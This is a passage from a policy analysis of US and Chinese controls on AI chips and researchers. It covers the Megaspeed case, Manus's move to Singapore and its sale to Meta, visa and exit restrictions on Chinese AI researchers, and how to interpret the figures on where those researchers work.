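Reuters reported that Chinese companies unconnected to Megaspeed also hurried to reserve Nvidia chips abroad in November because they feared the scandal would help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate. BIS acted before the Senate did.

The 90-day period for obtaining a licence applies only to services that had already begun, so a company that had merely reserved chips by 19 November probably does not qualify.

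Fear of a crackdown also increased demand for chips inside China. Grey-market traders began stockpiling restricted processors because buyers expected tougher action against smuggling. In the short term, the prospect of stricter controls encouraged both the lawful renting and the unlawful buying that the controls are meant to reduce.

The scandal more likely hastened the November rule, which some officials already wanted, than caused it. BIS announced the rule four days after Jensen Huang resigned, but its enforcement staff had been reviewing Chinese remote access since at least August, and the Commerce Department had earlier drafted and shelved a rule on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Either way, a company like Tencent, which rents its chips in Japan, can find that its access depends on the conduct of people it has no control over.

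The Megaspeed case has also complicated relations between governments. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, visited Washington on 12 and 13 November, and Singapore and the United States agreed to keep discussing the case (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*).

### Why companies move to Singapore, and the case of Manus

Some Chinese founders try to escape this kind of suspicion by moving the whole company. Stefanie Kam, a China specialist writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls this "China-shedding". Singapore attracts such companies because it has predictable laws, uses English and has credibility with Asian and Western investors. A company may move there to find customers, capital or staff, to comply with foreign regulations, or to look less Chinese.

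The US government designed its chip rules to take account of a company's ultimate parent as well as its address, so relocating alone does not avoid them. A White House spokesman, Matthew Middleton, told Newsweek that the most advanced chips should go to American innovators, "not Chinese shell companies". That description would be unfair to a start-up that had really moved its staff and management, but the start-up may struggle to prove that it had done so.

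Manus, a Chinese-founded company, seemed to have solved this problem by moving to Singapore and then selling itself to Meta. With an American owner, it would have passed the BIS test for chip buyers, which is based on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

China's commerce ministry announced an investigation of the sale to Meta in January 2026. Two months later, the government warned AI company founders against transferring talent abroad. On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the main state planning agency, ordered Meta to reverse the purchase on national security grounds. Meta said that the deal fully complied with the law and that it expected an appropriate resolution.

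Kam attributes the order to Chinese officials' concerns about where Manus had done its early research, who would control its core technology after the sale, and what its engineers would take to Meta. They also worried that a foreign headquarters could hide how much a company still depended on Chinese know-how. This is her interpretation, but it fits the warning to founders.

Her analysis also helps explain why Beijing treated Manus differently from the online retailer Shein, which moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2022. Shein's suppliers and merchants are still in China, while an AI start-up's main assets are its researchers, its models and what its staff know, all of which can move abroad.

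A relocated company that satisfies one government therefore gives the other a reason to object. Washington wants proof that the company has cut its ties to China before letting it use American chips freely, while Beijing may treat cutting those ties as the loss of a national asset. MicoMind, another Chinese AI start-up, has already distanced itself from American businesses after Beijing's warnings.

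Singapore risks becoming an unwitting channel for restricted chips. Kam proposes that Southeast Asian governments adopt a common checklist for AI investments, covering who finances and controls a company, where its technology came from and how it obtains its chips. She would apply it to any company with an obscure structure, whatever its nationality. A common checklist would help because a company that Singapore turned away could otherwise register in a country with looser checks. But most of the answers would come from the company itself, and Malaysia's demand for importers' names shows that a host government can verify little on its own.

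### Researchers under pressure from both sides

Mei, the Chinese researcher in Singapore, has broken no rule in any of the earlier examples, but the November rule could still seriously harm her. If her employer's data centre fails to get a licence and the company closes its training team, she loses the job on which her permit to live in Singapore depends. An American company there might want her skills but worry about her past employer. She could go home, but she may find it harder to leave again.

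#### Visas and suspicion in the United States

Chinese researchers in the United States have faced actual and proposed visa restrictions since 2018, including talk of banning Chinese students altogether. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes long delays in visa renewals that left people unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Several engineers and researchers said customs officers had confiscated and searched their electronic devices or those of people they knew.

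Prosecutors also brought a series of prominent cases against Chinese researchers, and many of those cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The survey does not measure how often officials singled people out, but people decide where to live partly by how safe they feel.

More recent measures exclude people by nationality rather than on individual suspicion. NASA blocked Chinese citizens from its systems in September 2025, and the government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 covered all foreigners.

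#### Limits on leaving China

China also puts pressure on the same people. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information there. Ang's source at Bright Data mentioned researchers who had to inform the government before leaving. Both reports describe instructions to particular people, and it is hard to know how many researchers they cover.

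China's exit and entry law already lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving if they decide that the trip may endanger national security. The warning to founders after the Manus sale suggests that officials now see AI expertise as a national security matter. A Chinese researcher who wants to take a job abroad may therefore have to worry about getting permission to leave China as well as permission to enter the host country.

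China has been much more welcoming to foreigners. It brought in new entry and exit rules in 2026, and over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative research grants, according to The New York Times. But it is also discouraging some of its own researchers from leaving, and foreign scientists who notice this may hesitate to come.

In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a Channel NewsAsia article, RSIS researcher Li says that leading researchers, founders and executives may still have the networks and money to cross borders. Students, mid-career engineers and founders of young companies may find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says, meaning the knowledge people pick up by working together and never write down.

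An American official might regard that as a success, since researchers could take this know-how home to China. But an American laboratory that no longer hires young Chinese engineers also stops learning from them.

### What the figures on researchers count

Two figures dominate the debate about where Chinese AI researchers work. They are easy to confuse, although they measure different things.

Sheehan and Zhuang began with a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. They tracked the 100 who had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved elsewhere. On average, less than 2% of the group left for China each year.

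This is good evidence that most leading Chinese researchers who had settled in the United States stayed there through several years of rising tension. But a first degree in China is only a rough guide to where someone comes from, and the researchers in the group are successful ones, who get visas and jobs more easily than most. The group also excludes anyone who never went to the United States, and the data end before the measures of 2026.

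The same article contains signs that fewer are arriving. Chinese institutions employed or taught 11% of the sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 28% in 2022, while American institutions' share fell from 59% to 42%. Over the same period, researchers with a first degree from China grew from 29% of the sample to nearly half. Sheehan and Zhuang think more of these researchers are choosing to stay in China from the start, though they call the data limited. The United States could therefore lose ground even if it keeps nearly all the researchers it already has.

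The other figure comes from The New York Times, which reported in October 2026 that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one person had made the opposite journey. This ratio compares the sizes of two groups in a single year. The smaller group is presumably American researchers working in China, not Chinese researchers who have returned home, because the article is about China's difficulty in recruiting foreigners.

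| | Carnegie, December 2025 | New York Times, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 87 of 100 stayed | 30 to one |
| Who it covers | Chinese-educated authors from one conference who were at American institutions in 2019 | Chinese AI researchers in the United States, compared with those who made the opposite move |
| Period | 2019 to 2025 | 2025 |
| What it measures | How many of a group remained | How lopsided the exchange of researchers is |
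| Common misreading | That Chinese researchers are still arriving at the old rate | That 30 Chinese researchers leave for every one who returns |

The ratio could stay near 30 to one for years even if Chinese students stopped coming to the United States, because it includes people who arrived long ago. Both the ratio and the Carnegie result suggest that the United States still has many Chinese researchers, but neither can show whether they came for access to computing.

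A small change in that group could matter a great deal. The ten researchers who moved to Chinese institutions include two start-up founders (one is Moonshot's Yang Zhilin), two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at some of China's best universities. If new restrictions persuaded ten of the remaining 87 to follow, the number who had gone to China would double.
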